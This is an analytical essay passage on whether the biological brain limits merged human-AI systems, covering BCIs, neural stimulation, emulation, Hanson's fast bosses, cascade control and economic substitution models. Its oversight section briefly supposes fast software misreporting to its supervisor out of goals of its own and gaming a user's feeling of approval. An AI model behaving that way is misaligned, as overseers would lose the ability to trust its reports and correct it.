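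Gustafson's assumption is reasonable for loading a program, but the amount of human judgement needed may grow with the job. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (Liang, 2026) models a job as E decisions, and in a fixed share of them the AI can't predict what the person wants. The person has to supply those answers, divide up the work, check it and correct mistakes. If each of these takes a fixed amount of effort per decision on average, total human effort is proportional to E. If the brain still had to do 5 percent of the enlarged job, the person would need 4,750 hours, and the speedup would again be capped at 20 times.

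Better AI lowers the human effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the size of the job. In Liang's simulation, an AI that could infer 99 percent of what the person wanted cut human effort to about a seventeenth, but doubling the job still doubled the effort. Better AI also reduces the number of checks a job needs, but a job twice as long still needs twice as many. If each step is right 99 percent of the time and the person wants at least an 80 percent chance that a stretch of work contains no error, they have to check every 22 steps. At 99.9 percent, they can check every 223 steps, so a job with 10,000 steps needs about 45 checks instead of 455.

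Liang calls the proportional result "essentially bookkeeping" because it follows from its assumptions. It fails if one instruction can settle thousands of later decisions, if automatic tests can replace human checks, or if the AI learns what the person wants during the job. The translation of Bun met the first two conditions, and a much larger program might not have needed a much longer guide. Gustafson's way around the limit therefore works best when the person can state what they want once and a machine can check the result, and works badly when people discover what they want by seeing what the software has done.

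People working with AI may also be tempted to take on too much. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a worker with limited time who can either put more effort into each project or take on more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, better AI always raises total output. If they overrate it, they give each project too little attention, and over some range better AI lowers total output. The result is theoretical and doesn't show how often this happens, but it describes a risk that grows as the job expands, because the worker has less time to notice that they overrated the AI.

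## Could an interface, stimulation or replacement make the biological part faster?

In the 100-hour job, faster software couldn't reduce the total below the person's 5 hours. To get below 5 hours, engineers would have to improve the connection between the brain and the software, make the brain tissue work faster, or replace the tissue.

### Is the connection the slow part?

Elon Musk thinks the slow rate of human communication is a limit. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*, from 2024, he says that even a benign AI would get bored waiting for people to produce a few words. If the AI communicates at terabits per second and the person at bits per second, "it's like talking to a tree". Speech also loses a lot of information, because the speaker has to compress a concept into a few syllables and hope that the listener interprets them correctly. He expected Neuralink's implants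 to reach 100 bits per second, then 1,000, and perhaps a megabit within five years.

A little over two years later, Neuralink's record was 11.32 bits per second, so reaching a megabit per second would still require a rate about 88,000 times higher. At roughly one bit per character of English, a megabit per second is 200,000 words a second, or about two novels. Nobody composes text nearly that fast, so most of the extra capacity would have to carry something other than finished sentences. Musk partly concedes this, saying that compressing an idea may help people work out what matters in it, and that a higher data rate would probably make them more verbose, just as apps grew bloated when memory became cheap.

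In *Living Together*, Lawrence (2017) gives some support to the idea of a powerful brain behind a narrow channel. He divides the amount an intelligence computes by the amount it can communicate, and gets a ratio of about 10 for a desktop computer and about 10¹⁶ for a person. The human figure assumes that the brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second and communicates 100 bits a second, which he compares to a Formula 1 engine on bicycle tyres. Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second would lower the human ratio to 10¹³, still about a trillion times the computer's.

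But a high ratio doesn't mean that finished thoughts are waiting to be output. A chess program may examine millions of positions a second and then output a single move. A faster cable wouldn't improve its play, because it spends nearly all its time searching.

Bostrom made a similar argument about input in *Superintelligence*. By his figures, the retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits a second, and the visual cortex is a large mass of tissue specialised for interpreting them. Sending in more data would do little to speed up thought unless the neural machinery that interprets it also improved. Because that machinery is almost the whole brain, the upgrade would amount to what he calls a "whole brain prosthesis", which is the same thing as artificial general intelligence. Anyone who could build that could run it on a computer outside the body, so the surgery would be unnecessary.

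An interface could let software do the interpreting and pass only its conclusions to the brain. Reading an AI-written summary is already a simple version of this. The person would reach a conclusion sooner, but only because the software had done the thinking.

Zheng and Meister estimate the rate of deliberate behaviour at about 10 bits per second, and they predict that a brain connected directly to a computer would still communicate at roughly that rate. They are extrapolating from ordinary behaviour. Neuralink's cursor record fits this prediction well but provides little evidence about electrodes outside the motor cortex.

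Angle, who sells high-capacity implants, mostly agrees. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, written for Paradromics, he argues that more sensory input is unlikely to raise cognitive throughput. He defends high data rates for other reasons. A device may have to record a great deal of neural activity to find one slow decision in it, just as a speed camera needs a detailed image to read the few characters on a licence plate. He also thinks people want to see the Grand Canyon and swing the golf club, which a text channel can't let them do. He suggests that if any part of a person needs replacing for speed, the best candidate may be thinking.

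### Which delays a direct link removes

A direct link can remove the delays that come after the brain has decided what to say or do. In 2025, researchers tested a speech-implant system on a paralysed woman called Ann, whose previous device had needed nearly 23 seconds per sentence, according to ZME Science. The new one decodes her brain activity in steps of 80 milliseconds, according to ScienceAlert, and reaches up to 90 words a minute on some sets of phrases.

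*An instantaneous voice-synthesis neuroprosthesis* (2025) describes a faster device for a man with ALS. It uses 256 microelectrodes in a brain region that controls the speech muscles, and it lets him change his intonation and sing short melodies. Notebookcheck gives its delay as 25 milliseconds, and UC Davis, where the team works, calls the delay undetectable. Sergey Stavisky, a senior researcher on the team, compares their earlier brain-to-text system to text messaging and this one to a voice call. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* lists a June 2026 paper by Stavisky and his colleagues on long-term independent use of an implant for speech and cursor control, which is progress in reliability and matters at least as much as reducing the delay by another few milliseconds.

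Cutting a delay from 23 seconds to a fraction of a second makes conversation much easier. But people who can speak have no such delay, so these devices could at best match their ordinary speech. One of the researchers who worked with Ann told Popular Science, in *Brain implant helps woman with paralysis speak with her own voice again*, that the decoder picks up signals "after we've decided what to say", so the implant doesn't change how long she takes to decide.

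Electrodes could record signals earlier in the process, but those signals are less settled. Jiang points out that a word can be active in the language system while it is only one of several candidates, and that people prepare actions and then cancel them. The person would therefore have to confirm which of the decoded signals they meant. If a decoder produced a 20-word instruction instantly, reading it through at 250 words a minute would take 4.8 seconds, compared with 8 seconds to dictate it at 150 words a minute. That saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold gain Musk has in mind.

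Predicting what the person wants can save more time. In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines a morning in 2027 when she wears a headband while looking at an AI agent's work. She spends ten seconds each on a plot, a paragraph and some equations. The software turns her confusion and annoyance into three requests, totalling 48 words, and sends them without asking her. The exchange takes 30 seconds. It would have taken 102 seconds if she had typed the requests at 40 words a minute, and about 49 if she had dictated them, so the headband is 3.4 times as fast as typing and 1.6 times as fast as speaking. No decoder could reduce the time below the 30 seconds she spends looking.

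Such a device could still help in a way these times don't reflect. People leave out much of what they know and want because writing it down is tedious. If software picked up more of that context, it could ask fewer questions and leave less of the job to the brain. The system would then wait for the brain less often, even though the brain would be no faster.

Bashkansky left OpenAI in July 2026 for Conduit, a company that trains models to turn brain activity into text. She expects that by 2035, signals written into her brain will make her thinking "the fastest it's ever been even when I turn my AI off". She calls her scenes of the future optimistic but highly plausible. The progress she reports is in reading the brain, where each tenfold increase in hours of data brings the model's predictions closer to what people wrote by about the same amount. Good results in reading are weak evidence that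 writing signals into the brain will speed up thought.

### Moving a finger before its owner does

Electrical stimulation can make people react faster. A small current through the skin contracts a muscle, and in *Preemptive Action*, Kasahara, Nishida and Lopes (2019) used this to test how far a machine could get ahead of a person before the person noticed. Twelve volunteers tapped a target on a touchscreen as soon as it appeared, taking 267 milliseconds on average without stimulation. In 50 further trials each, a pulse bent the ring finger at a random moment between 200 milliseconds before the target appeared and 400 milliseconds after. The volunteers rated every tap from 1 ("I did not do it") to 7 ("I did it").

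When the pulse came at the same moment as the target, the taps were extremely fast, but the average rating was only 1.25. When it came about 300 milliseconds later, the rating rose to 6.81, but by then the volunteers had gained no time. Kasahara and colleagues fitted a curve between these extremes:

A = 1 / (1 + e^(k(g − t₀)))

Here A is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, g is the time gained in milliseconds, k is 0.017 and t₀ is 77.6. A falls from 0.79 with no gain to 0.49 at 80 milliseconds and 0.20 at 160. The researchers chose 80 milliseconds as the best compromise, although by then the feeling of having acted is about half gone. Some people lost that feeling much more abruptly than others.

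A second experiment, with 12 new volunteers, showed that the extra speed came from the device. The pulse now came 160 milliseconds after the target and again produced taps faster than the volunteers could on their own. But the taps were not significantly faster when the volunteers tried to tap than when they relaxed and let the device do it. The computer that displayed the target also controlled the pulse, so it could trigger a tap without waiting for the volunteers to react. Those who were trying to tap often felt they had caused the taps themselves. The researchers had also deliberately designed the task so that the volunteers had nothing to decide.

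Tanaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Myo Action*, restored choice to the task. Volunteers had to press for a green light and keep still for a red one. The older method made the finger press whatever the colour, so they got only 50.4 percent of the trials right, and on red lights they rated their control at 1.5 out of 7. The new device stimulates the muscle only after detecting electrical activity in it, which shows that the person has already committed to moving. This still saves time because a stimulated muscle contracts sooner. In an earlier study that Tanaka and colleagues cite, the delay before contraction was 9.7 milliseconds with stimulation and 22.8 without.

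With the new device, the rating on red lights rose to 6.1 and accuracy to 89.2 percent. In a test with no choice, reaction times fell from 198.6 to 175.3 milliseconds. So a device that waits for the person's decision saves about 23 milliseconds, compared with about 80 for one that doesn't. The two experiments differed in other ways, but most of the larger gain probably came from moving before the brain had finished deciding. Tanaka and colleagues also report that magnetic stimulation of the brain, too weak to cause a movement by itself, sped up reactions by only 8 milliseconds.

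Twenty-three milliseconds might win a point in table tennis. Off a ten-second choice, it takes less than a quarter of one percent.

### Could the tissue itself run faster?

Conduction between brain regions speeds up with age until at least 30. Dorien van Blooijs and colleagues measured it in 74 people who had electrodes implanted to treat epilepsy (*Developmental Trajectory of Transmission Speed in the Human Brain*, 2023). They sent a small pulse through one electrode and timed the response at others. Signals travelled at about 2 metres per second in four-year-olds and about 4 in people in their thirties. These speeds are lower than those of the axons alone because the delay also includes the time the receiving neurons take to respond.

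Healthy brains therefore roughly double their conduction speed without surgery, but people in their thirties don't think twice as fast as they did when they were younger. Joseph Thompson and colleagues (2014) studied more than 3,000 players of the video game StarCraft 2 and found that responses began to slow at about 24, an age at which van Blooijs's patients were still gaining conduction speed. The comparison is loose because much else changes with age, but it suggests that conduction isn't the main limit on how quickly adults make decisions.

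Faster conduction would shorten only part of each step. Suppose a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross the brain and the next neuron takes another 15 to add up its inputs and fire. Doubling the conduction speed cuts the step from 30 to 22.5 milliseconds, a saving of 25 percent. Between neighbouring neurons, where conduction takes only about one millisecond of 16, it saves about 3 percent. Shortening the rest of the step would require leakier membranes and more energy. Speeding up only some axons might even do harm, because a neuron responds best when its inputs arrive together.

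Bashkansky would like her brain to be as efficient and neuroplastic as it was when she was 18. Plasticity, the ability of neural connections to change, is different from speed. Jiang thinks stimulation may guide plasticity and help people learn faster, though he doubts that anyone could upload a skill. One pianist's pattern of brain activity would have to fit another's hands, muscles, senses and past practice. Someone who learned faster and so knew a subject better might need less time to decide, but each new decision would still go through the same neurons.

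### Twenty seconds of running in just over one

The best evidence that brains can run faster than behaviour comes from the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory and navigation. It contains place cells, neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in order. When it pauses or sleeps, they often fire again in the same order but much faster, which neuroscientists call replay.

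In *Hippocampal Replay of Extended Experience* (2009), Thomas Davidson, Fabian Kloosterman and Matthew Wilson recorded replay in rats on a track about 10 metres long. The replayed position moved at about 8 metres per second, 16 times as fast as a rat running at half a metre per second. People seem to do something similar, which Yunzhe Liu and colleagues (2019) detected in magnetic recordings of volunteers who had learned sequences of pictures. During rest, the brain patterns for successive pictures followed each other about 50 milliseconds apart, or 20 a second, whereas people seem to manage three or four deliberate operations a second.

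Neurons can go through a familiar sequence much faster than people or rats act it out. This rules out the simplest explanation for slow thought, that the cells can't go any faster, but deliberation may not be able to run at the same speed.

Replay mostly runs through places and events the brain has already learned, although it can rearrange them, as it did in Liu's volunteers. Replaying a learned sequence takes far less time than working out a new one. When someone weighs two plans, each step may depend on the result of the last, and an unfamiliar plan has no stored sequence to replay. People also can't report their replay or direct it at will, so it doesn't give them a faster stream of conscious thought that an interface could tap.

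Replay speed is also a poor measure of how fast an animal chooses. A rat that picks one of 16 familiar routes makes a 4-bit choice, however long the route is. Replaying a 10-metre route takes 1.25 seconds, so even if one replay were enough to make the choice, the rate would be about 3 bits per second.

Kenneth Kay and colleagues (2020) found something closer to deliberation. As rats approached a fork in a maze, their place cells alternated between representing the left and right paths about eight times a second. The researchers could not tell from this whether the rats were weighing the two options. If they were, they were doing it faster than humans seem to deliberate, but still one option at a time.

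### Replacing the brain piece by piece

If neither a better connection nor faster tissue helps much, engineers could try to replace the tissue. Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola describe a gradual way to do this in *Coalescing Minds* (2012). They imagine an exocortex, an artificial extension that connects with the brain as seamlessly as the brain's own parts connect with each other. The person would use it for more and more of their thinking. As the biological brain aged, their memories and personality would move to the exocortex, until the person could survive losing the biological brain. Sotala and Valpola were mainly interested in uploading and joining minds, but an exocortex could in principle also run faster than tissue.

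Nobody has built anything close to this. In one of the closest experiments, Robert Hampson and colleagues tested a memory implant in epilepsy patients in 2018. They modelled how one part of each patient's hippocampus normally responds to another, then stimulated the tissue with the patterns the model predicted. The patients' recall improved by about a third. The device helped living tissue work without replacing any of it, and the researchers made no claim about speed.

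Even if replacement parts worked perfectly, a partly replaced brain would gain little speed. Suppose a thought takes one second and consists of 100 serial steps of 10 milliseconds each. The table shows how long the thought would take if replacement parts performed some of the steps 1,000 times faster.

| Steps replaced | Time for the thought | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 second | 1 |
| 50 of 100 | 0.5 seconds | 2 |
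| 90 of 100 | 0.1 seconds | 9.9 |
| 99 of 100 | 0.011 seconds | 91 |
| All 100 | 0.001 seconds | 1,000 |

Amdahl's law applies within the brain as well. The remaining biological tissue limits the overall speed, so most of the gain comes from the last few steps of replacement. Thinking a hundred times faster would require replacing nearly all the tissue involved in the thought.

Even the modest gains in the middle of the table may not be achievable. A replacement part that finished early would have to wait for the slower tissue around it, and signals that arrived at the wrong moment could disturb that tissue. For safety, surgeons would probably want each new part to run at biological speed while any tissue depended on it, so the speed-up would come all at once, after the last of that tissue was gone.

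### Running the brain as software

Whole brain emulation would reach the bottom row of the table in one step. It needs a map of the brain's neurons and connections, a model of how each neuron behaves, and a computer that can run all the neuron models. Mapping has made progress. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simple simulation that predicted which neurons control feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about half a billion synapses.

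A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as the strength of each synapse and how it changes with learning. In 2025, another team simulated an entire mouse cortex on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, using realistic neurons but without copying the wiring of any particular mouse. The simulation ran many times slower than a living brain. So although speed is one of the main attractions of emulation, detailed simulations of mammalian brain tissue are still slower than the tissue itself.

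Better hardware could change that, but the time chips take to exchange signals would still limit the speed. Suppose an emulation updates every neuron once per millisecond of brain time, and the chips have to exchange signals after each update. If an exchange takes 10 microseconds, as in the earlier example of a language model spread over several chips, the emulation can run at most 100 times faster than a brain, however many chips it uses. At that speed, a choice that takes ten seconds in a living brain would take a tenth of a second, and a rate of 10 bits per second would become 1,000. The emulated person would still think about one thing at a time, but because software is easy to copy, many copies of that person could run at once in different places.

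In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, a dialogue with mishka, Nathan Helm-Burger prefers emulation to merging. He would restrict an emulation to the rules that govern biological neurons, which would still let it run much faster than a brain. The easiest way to make a merged system more powerful is to expand the AI. He admits that an emulation would be tempted to break the rules and rewrite itself, and he expects emulation to arrive too late to help with the near-term dangers of powerful AI. Mishka thinks non-invasive interfaces could advance much sooner.

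If full replacement or emulation succeeded, it would remove the speed limit by removing the biological part. The result would be two pieces of software working together, one of them derived from a human brain. Whether the brain-derived software is still the same person is a philosophical question that its speed doesn't affect. The answer matters to anyone who wants to merge to keep a say in what AI does, because an emulation that is only a copy would give that say to someone else. A person who kept her own brain while a copy of it ran a hundred times faster would still make decisions at her original speed.

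## Does the slowest part have to matter least?

Engineers can't make a living brain much faster without replacing it, so a person who keeps theirs would remain the slowest part of a merged system. Whether they would also matter least depends on what we measure. We could measure the brain's share of the computation, its share of the decisions, how much the outcome would change if the person chose differently (their influence), or how much a little more of their time would add (their marginal value).

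### Four measures of consequence

The slow part may be the larger one by the first measure. A model the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro does about ten trillion operations a second when it writes 100 tokens a second, and Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is a hundred times higher. The brain therefore does about 99 percent of the computing if the system runs one copy of the model, and about 1 percent if it runs 10,000. We can't infer much from either share about who is in charge.

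The brain would usually make a tiny share of the decisions, but those few can affect many of the others. In the 100-hour job that a merged system finishes a thousand times faster, the person has time for 36 ten-second choices. If the software makes 36,000 choices of its own, the person makes 0.1 percent of the total. But if the job is to plan a hospital, one of those 36 might be whether to build it in the north or the south of the city, and thousands of the software's choices about roads, drains and doors would depend on it.

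We measure a person's influence on a decision by keeping the software's way of working fixed, changing her choice and comparing the results. This is different from asking what would happen if she weren't there. Suppose she picks the north for a hospital, and the software would also have picked the north without her. Removing her would change nothing, but if she had picked the south, the hospital would be in the south. So we need to consider the range of choices she might realistically make, not only the one she made.

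More of a person's time can be valuable even when that person has no influence on what is decided. If someone has to approve each insurance claim, another hour of her time lets 20 more through, while faster software adds none. That is true even if she approves every claim, so that her judgement affects none of them. Conversely, someone who chose a hospital's site in one minute had a great deal of influence, but a second minute of thought might have added nothing.

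Some people want to merge with AI to influence what it does. An employer deciding whether to pay for the biological part would probably care more about that part's marginal value.

### Why a boss might need to be fast

In June 2026 roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator who has worked at OpenAI, asked what a "meat brain" would be doing amid so much fast machinery. The intuition behind the question is that other parts of such a system could do any of the brain's jobs faster.

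In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson works out a related argument in detail. He describes a future society in which whole brain emulations, or ems, do most of the work. The cost of running an em rises roughly in proportion to its speed, so firms have to decide which workers are worth running faster, and Hanson expects them to choose the bosses.

*Fast Em Bosses*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, gives his reasons. A faster mind can out-think a slower one in a negotiation, and the most important negotiations take place near the top of a firm. Speed also helps with coordination. Two ems doing related tasks have to keep each other informed, while one em running twice as fast can do both. The single em may be less well suited to one of the tasks and loses time switching between them, but it is still the better choice when coordination matters enough. Hanson imagines one very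 fast em filling the top thousand or more management jobs in a large organisation.

*Video Robin Hanson Uploads Economics 101*, a forum discussion of one of his talks, repeats a smaller example. A firm with 256 workers in teams of four needs 64 line bosses, 16 managers above them, 4 vice presidents and a chief executive, so messages have to pass through several layers. Hanson's alternative is a single boss running about 21 times as fast as the workers, which matches the 21 managers above the line bosses (16 + 4 + 1). If cost is proportional to speed, the fast boss costs as much as those 21 managers, but the firm no longer loses anything in the messages between them.

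If this is right, a human brain would coordinate thousands of AI agents poorly, but it could still be important. Hanson argues that ems in important jobs run fast because somebody thinks the speed is worth paying for, so their speed is a result of their importance. Firms also give their most important executives private jets, but an executive who takes the train may be just as important. And every candidate for boss in Hanson's firm is an emulated person who could do the job at any speed the firm pays for. In a merged system, the person's place depends on whether the system serves their goals, and software could coordinate the agents on their behalf, as a chief executive does for a company's owners.

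Hanson also thinks some important jobs don't need the highest speed. He expects a few slow ems to be trusted with capital that pays off only in the long run. He expects an em that manages a physical system to have a response time close to that system's shortest natural period. By that standard, a human brain is fast enough to manage a forest but far too slow to manage a power grid's circuit breakers. He explains human reaction times by saying that the body moves too slowly for a faster brain to be worthwhile, which resembles Buzsáki's idea about muscles.

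More worryingly, Hanson expects that when minds of different speeds meet, the slower one will be more transparent and the faster one more opaque. Ems can deal with this by moving temporarily to faster hardware, as line managers in his scenario do to meet with their boss, but a person with a biological brain can't. The software could study every likely reply before the person finished hearing the question, and the person would have no comparable chance to study the software.

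### Slow parts that set the target

Elon Musk was more hopeful in a 2017 interview that Bashkansky quotes. He said that with a tight enough connection, the AI "wouldn't be 'other'". It would be part of the person, and would relate to the cortex as the cortex relates to the limbic system, a group of deeper brain structures involved in emotion, motivation and memory. For example, hunger can lead someone to spend half an hour choosing a restaurant and finding a way to get there, even though the cortex does nearly all of that planning.

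Some evidence suggests that intelligence works badly without this kind of direction. Antonio Damasio's *Descartes' Error* (1994) describes a patient called Elliot who had lost tissue in a part of the frontal lobes that connects planning with emotion. He still did well on intelligence tests, but he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort his papers, and he lost his job and his savings. The damaged tissue was cortex, so the case supports Musk's comparison only indirectly.

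The comparison is also more about simplicity than speed. Emotional reactions are often quicker than deliberate thought, so the limbic system isn't a slow part directing a fast one. It has other advantages a person joined to software would lack. It evolved with the cortex and depends on the same body, so both die if the cortex plans badly enough. Hunger also continues until the person eats, so a failed plan gets noticed.

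Even so, people have found ways to satisfy the signal without meeting the need. An artificial sweetener tastes like sugar but provides almost no energy. Software could similarly learn to produce a feeling of approval in its user without giving them what they wanted, even though the user had set the target.

One of Bashkansky's imagined scenes shows how loose this direction might be. While making coffee, she briefly thinks about a job candidate she will meet for lunch the next day. The software infers that she might want to show the candidate an updated chart and assigns an agent to prepare it. Her thought started the work, so she had some influence over it, but she never decided that the chart needed updating.

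Engineers often put a slow controller in charge of a fast one, an arrangement called cascade control. To heat a tank of liquid, an outer controller measures the temperature and sets how much steam should flow through the heating pipes. An inner controller adjusts the valve to maintain that flow, and corrects for a drop in steam pressure before the tank cools. The outer controller is slower, but it still determines how hot the tank gets. Engineers usually want the inner controller to respond at least three to five times as fast, because at similar speeds the outer one would change the target before the inner one had reached it, and the two could work against each other.

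This works only if the outer controller can notice and correct errors before they do damage. Suppose an error grows by d per minute, and the person checks every T minutes and needs L minutes to understand the problem and respond. The error can then reach d × (T + L).

If the software has misread a budget and is wasting $100 a minute, an hourly check and a ten-minute response limit the loss to $7,000. If it works ten times faster and wastes $1,000 a minute, the loss can reach $70,000. To keep it at $7,000, the person would have to notice and respond within seven minutes, but responding alone takes ten, so no schedule of checks can solve this. A spending cap set in advance could, but it catches only the kinds of error that somebody foresaw.

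Reacting more strongly doesn't make up for a delay. In an unfamiliar shower, people often turn the tap too far before the hot water arrives. In the simplest model, a controller corrects the error at a rate K times its size, but acts on what the error was L minutes earlier. The error dies out only if K × L is less than π/2, or about 1.57. With a ten-minute delay, K has to stay below about 16 percent per minute, or each overshoot will be larger than the last.

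The tank's outer controller also has its own thermometer, so it doesn't rely on the steam valve to report the temperature. A person supervising fast software would often have to rely on a summary that the same software wrote. Unlike a steam valve, the software might also have goals of its own that give it a reason to misreport.

The ratio of the two speeds matters less than whether the person can respond before a mistake becomes irreversible. Someone may have months to reconsider a hospital's location, even if the software has already drawn a thousand floor plans. In a share trade that is over in a millisecond, the person's only useful role is to decide beforehand whether the software may trade at all.

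### Kurzweil thinks the person would be the whole system

Ray Kurzweil accepts that the biological part will become insignificant by most measures and doesn't see this as a loss for the person. *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), argues that machine intelligence inside the brain will at least double in power each year while biological intelligence has a fixed capacity, so the nonbiological portion "will ultimately predominate". If the two portions started equal and the machine portion doubled every year, the biological portion would make up about a thousandth of the total after ten years and a billionth after thirty. In *The Man-Machine Merger*, a Qualcomm interview, Kurzweil predicts that the nonbiological portion will be a billion times greater.

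He isn't troubled by this because he thinks the larger portion would also be us. In the same interview he describes external tools as already "part of who we are", and in the book he writes that future machines will be human even if they are not biological. The speed objection treats the brain as the person and the software as something attached to it. If the person is the whole system, the brain could matter about as little to what they think as a left hand does now, and the thinking would still be theirs.

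In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), Kurzweil himself raises the problem that an emulation may be only a copy, imagining one that claims to be him while "old Ray" still exists in the original brain. A gradual merger avoids having two claimants, but it doesn't settle what happens if the biological and digital portions disagree. Suppose the biological portion wants to keep the family house and the digital portion, a billion times larger, wants to sell it. If the person is the whole system, the person has decided to sell. That might not reassure someone who merged so that their present wishes would still count.

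Kurzweil has a different answer for people who stay biological. He expects superhuman intelligences to seem like their devoted servants, because granting their wishes would take only a trivial part of the available intellectual power. A person might then get nearly everything they asked for while doing almost none of the thinking. But this would depend on the machines' reverence for them, and they would have no way to insist. Kurzweil raises this worry in an invented dialogue in the same chapter. When a woman called Molly hears how much the machines of 2048 revere their biological heritage, she replies that being a "revered pet" is not what she had in mind.

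### What more machine does to the value of the human

Economists have a standard formula for how the value of one input changes when another becomes abundant. Let H be the amount the person contributes, M the amount the machine contributes, and Y their joint output:

Y = [aH^r + (1 − a)M^r]^(1/r)

The weight a determines how much the human contribution counts when H and M are equal. The exponent r determines how easily one can replace the other, which is measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 − r). If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and a lot of one can't make up for a lack of the other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes.

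Suppose a is 0.5, the person contributes 1 and the machine contributes 1,000. With r = −1, the part in square brackets is 0.5 + 0.5/1,000, or 0.5005, so output is 1/0.5005, or about 2. This is Amdahl's law for a job where the brain still does half the work. With r = 0.5, the part in brackets is 0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000, or about 16.3, and squaring it gives an output of about 266.

The human share is aH^r divided by everything in the brackets. Written as a decimal, it is also the percentage by which output rises when the human contribution rises by 1 percent. With r = −1 the share is 0.5/0.5005, or 99.9 percent, while with r = 0.5 it is 0.5/16.3, or about 3 percent.

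| r | Elasticity σ | Joint output | Human share | Share × output | Output without the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 99.9% | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 50% | 15.8 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 266 | 3.1% | 8.2 | 250 |
| 1 | unlimited | 500.5 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 500 |

The machine contributes a thousand times as much as the person in every row, so the elasticity explains why the human share varies from nearly everything to nearly nothing. The machine's share divided by the human share is ((1 − a)/a) × (M/H)^r. A faster machine therefore raises the human share when r is negative and lowers it when r is positive. If the machine's contribution grew to a million times the person's, the human share would rise to 99.9999 percent with r = −1 and fall to 0.1 percent with r = 0.5.

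The value of the human contribution depends on the total output as well as the person's share of it. With r = −1, the person accounts for nearly all of an output of 2. With r = 0.5, they account for only 3 percent of an output of 266, but that is about 8, four times as much. A little more human effort would add more in the second system, even though the human share is smaller. Before the machine improved, when both contributed 1, the value of the human contribution was 0.5 in every row. It has since risen in every row except the last, where the machine is a perfect substitute.

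The last column shows how easily the system could do without the person. With r = −1, removing them reduces output to zero. With r = 0.5, output falls from 266 to 250, a 6 percent loss that a rival might accept to avoid waiting for a person.

None of these numbers measures influence. H measures the amount of work but not how that work affects the outcome, so the formula treats a thoughtful decision and a compulsory signature the same if the system needs both equally.

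### How replaceable is human work?

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, think complements are the better description of the economy so far. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they model production as a large number of tasks. A machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below 1, which makes each task a "weak link". Even if a firm could do an infinite amount of every task except one, that task would still limit its total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones gives an example close to a merged system: computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

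Jones and Tonetti use a baseline elasticity of 0.3. They chose it from studies of how easily capital replaces labour, whose estimates mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they treat those estimates as upper limits for the elasticity between tasks. With σ at 0.3, the person and the machine in the table's example would produce only about 1.35 together, and nearly all of it would count as the human share.

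The history of computers fits this picture. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of US private business income that pays for computers fell from 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent. Computing power became so abundant that its price fell faster than its use grew, as the formula predicts for the fast-growing input when r is negative.

This evidence applies to a merged system only with caution, because the estimates describe whole industries over decades, and nobody has measured the elasticity between a brain and the software connected to it. Jones and Tonetti's paper is also a preliminary draft, and they had to estimate which tasks firms had automated by asking ChatGPT, which they call a "heroic measurement". Still, their model implies that person and machine in a merged system are complements only because the machine can't yet do some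 tasks well or cheaply. Once it can do them all, the two become substitutes, and the human share can collapse after rising for years.

Jones and Tonetti expect the last weak links to take a long time to automate. Even if the whole economy automated like the computer industry, their model puts the explosion in growth at around 2060. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks disagreement about weak links explains much of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of people who work on AI. In *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), for example, Bayesian Investor thinks automation will come earlier, so he expects annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

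In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Yale economist Pascual Restrepo assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work if it has enough computing power. He calls work a bottleneck if growth can't continue without it, and supplementary otherwise. In his model, the economy automates all the bottleneck work as computing power grows. Output then becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, as in the last row of the table. Wages settle at the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce a person's work, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

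That doesn't make people poorer in Restrepo's model. IP Carrier (2025), a blog on technology and business, quotes him as saying that average wages would be higher than before such AI existed. Labour's share falls to almost nothing because total income grows much more than wages do. So people can live comfortably on a near-zero share, and they can have a 99.9 percent share while producing very little.

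People might also keep many of their jobs. Restrepo suggests that much of today's work may never be automated because it isn't essential for growth, and Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that computing power may go instead to bottlenecks such as reducing existential risks. The equivalent in a merged system would be a brain that still makes many of the decisions, but only minor ones that aren't worth handing to the software, such as what to have for dinner.

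Decisions about what the person wants seem the hardest for software to replace. Software may learn to judge which of two cancer treatments works better, but the patient knows best whether she would accept more pain for a few more months of life. Still, software might learn to predict her answer correctly 99 times out of 100. For a hospital that wants to treat patients quickly, the prediction would be a nearly perfect substitute for asking her. She would keep some influence as long as the prediction followed her actual wishes, because a different wish would lead to a different treatment. When the prediction was wrong, she would have no influence unless somebody asked her.

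## What do existing combinations of people and machines show?

No existing combination of person and machine is fully merged, because the two exchange far less information than two parts of one mind would. These combinations can still test parts of the speed objection. Correspondence chess gives people days to think about each move, so it shows how much they add when their slowness hardly matters. BCIs with AI copilots show how a person and software can share decisions when very little information gets out of the brain. Laboratory experiments compare human-AI teams with the person and the AI each working alone, and work at software companies shows what people do when AI agents produce work faster than anyone can check it.

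### Chess with an engine

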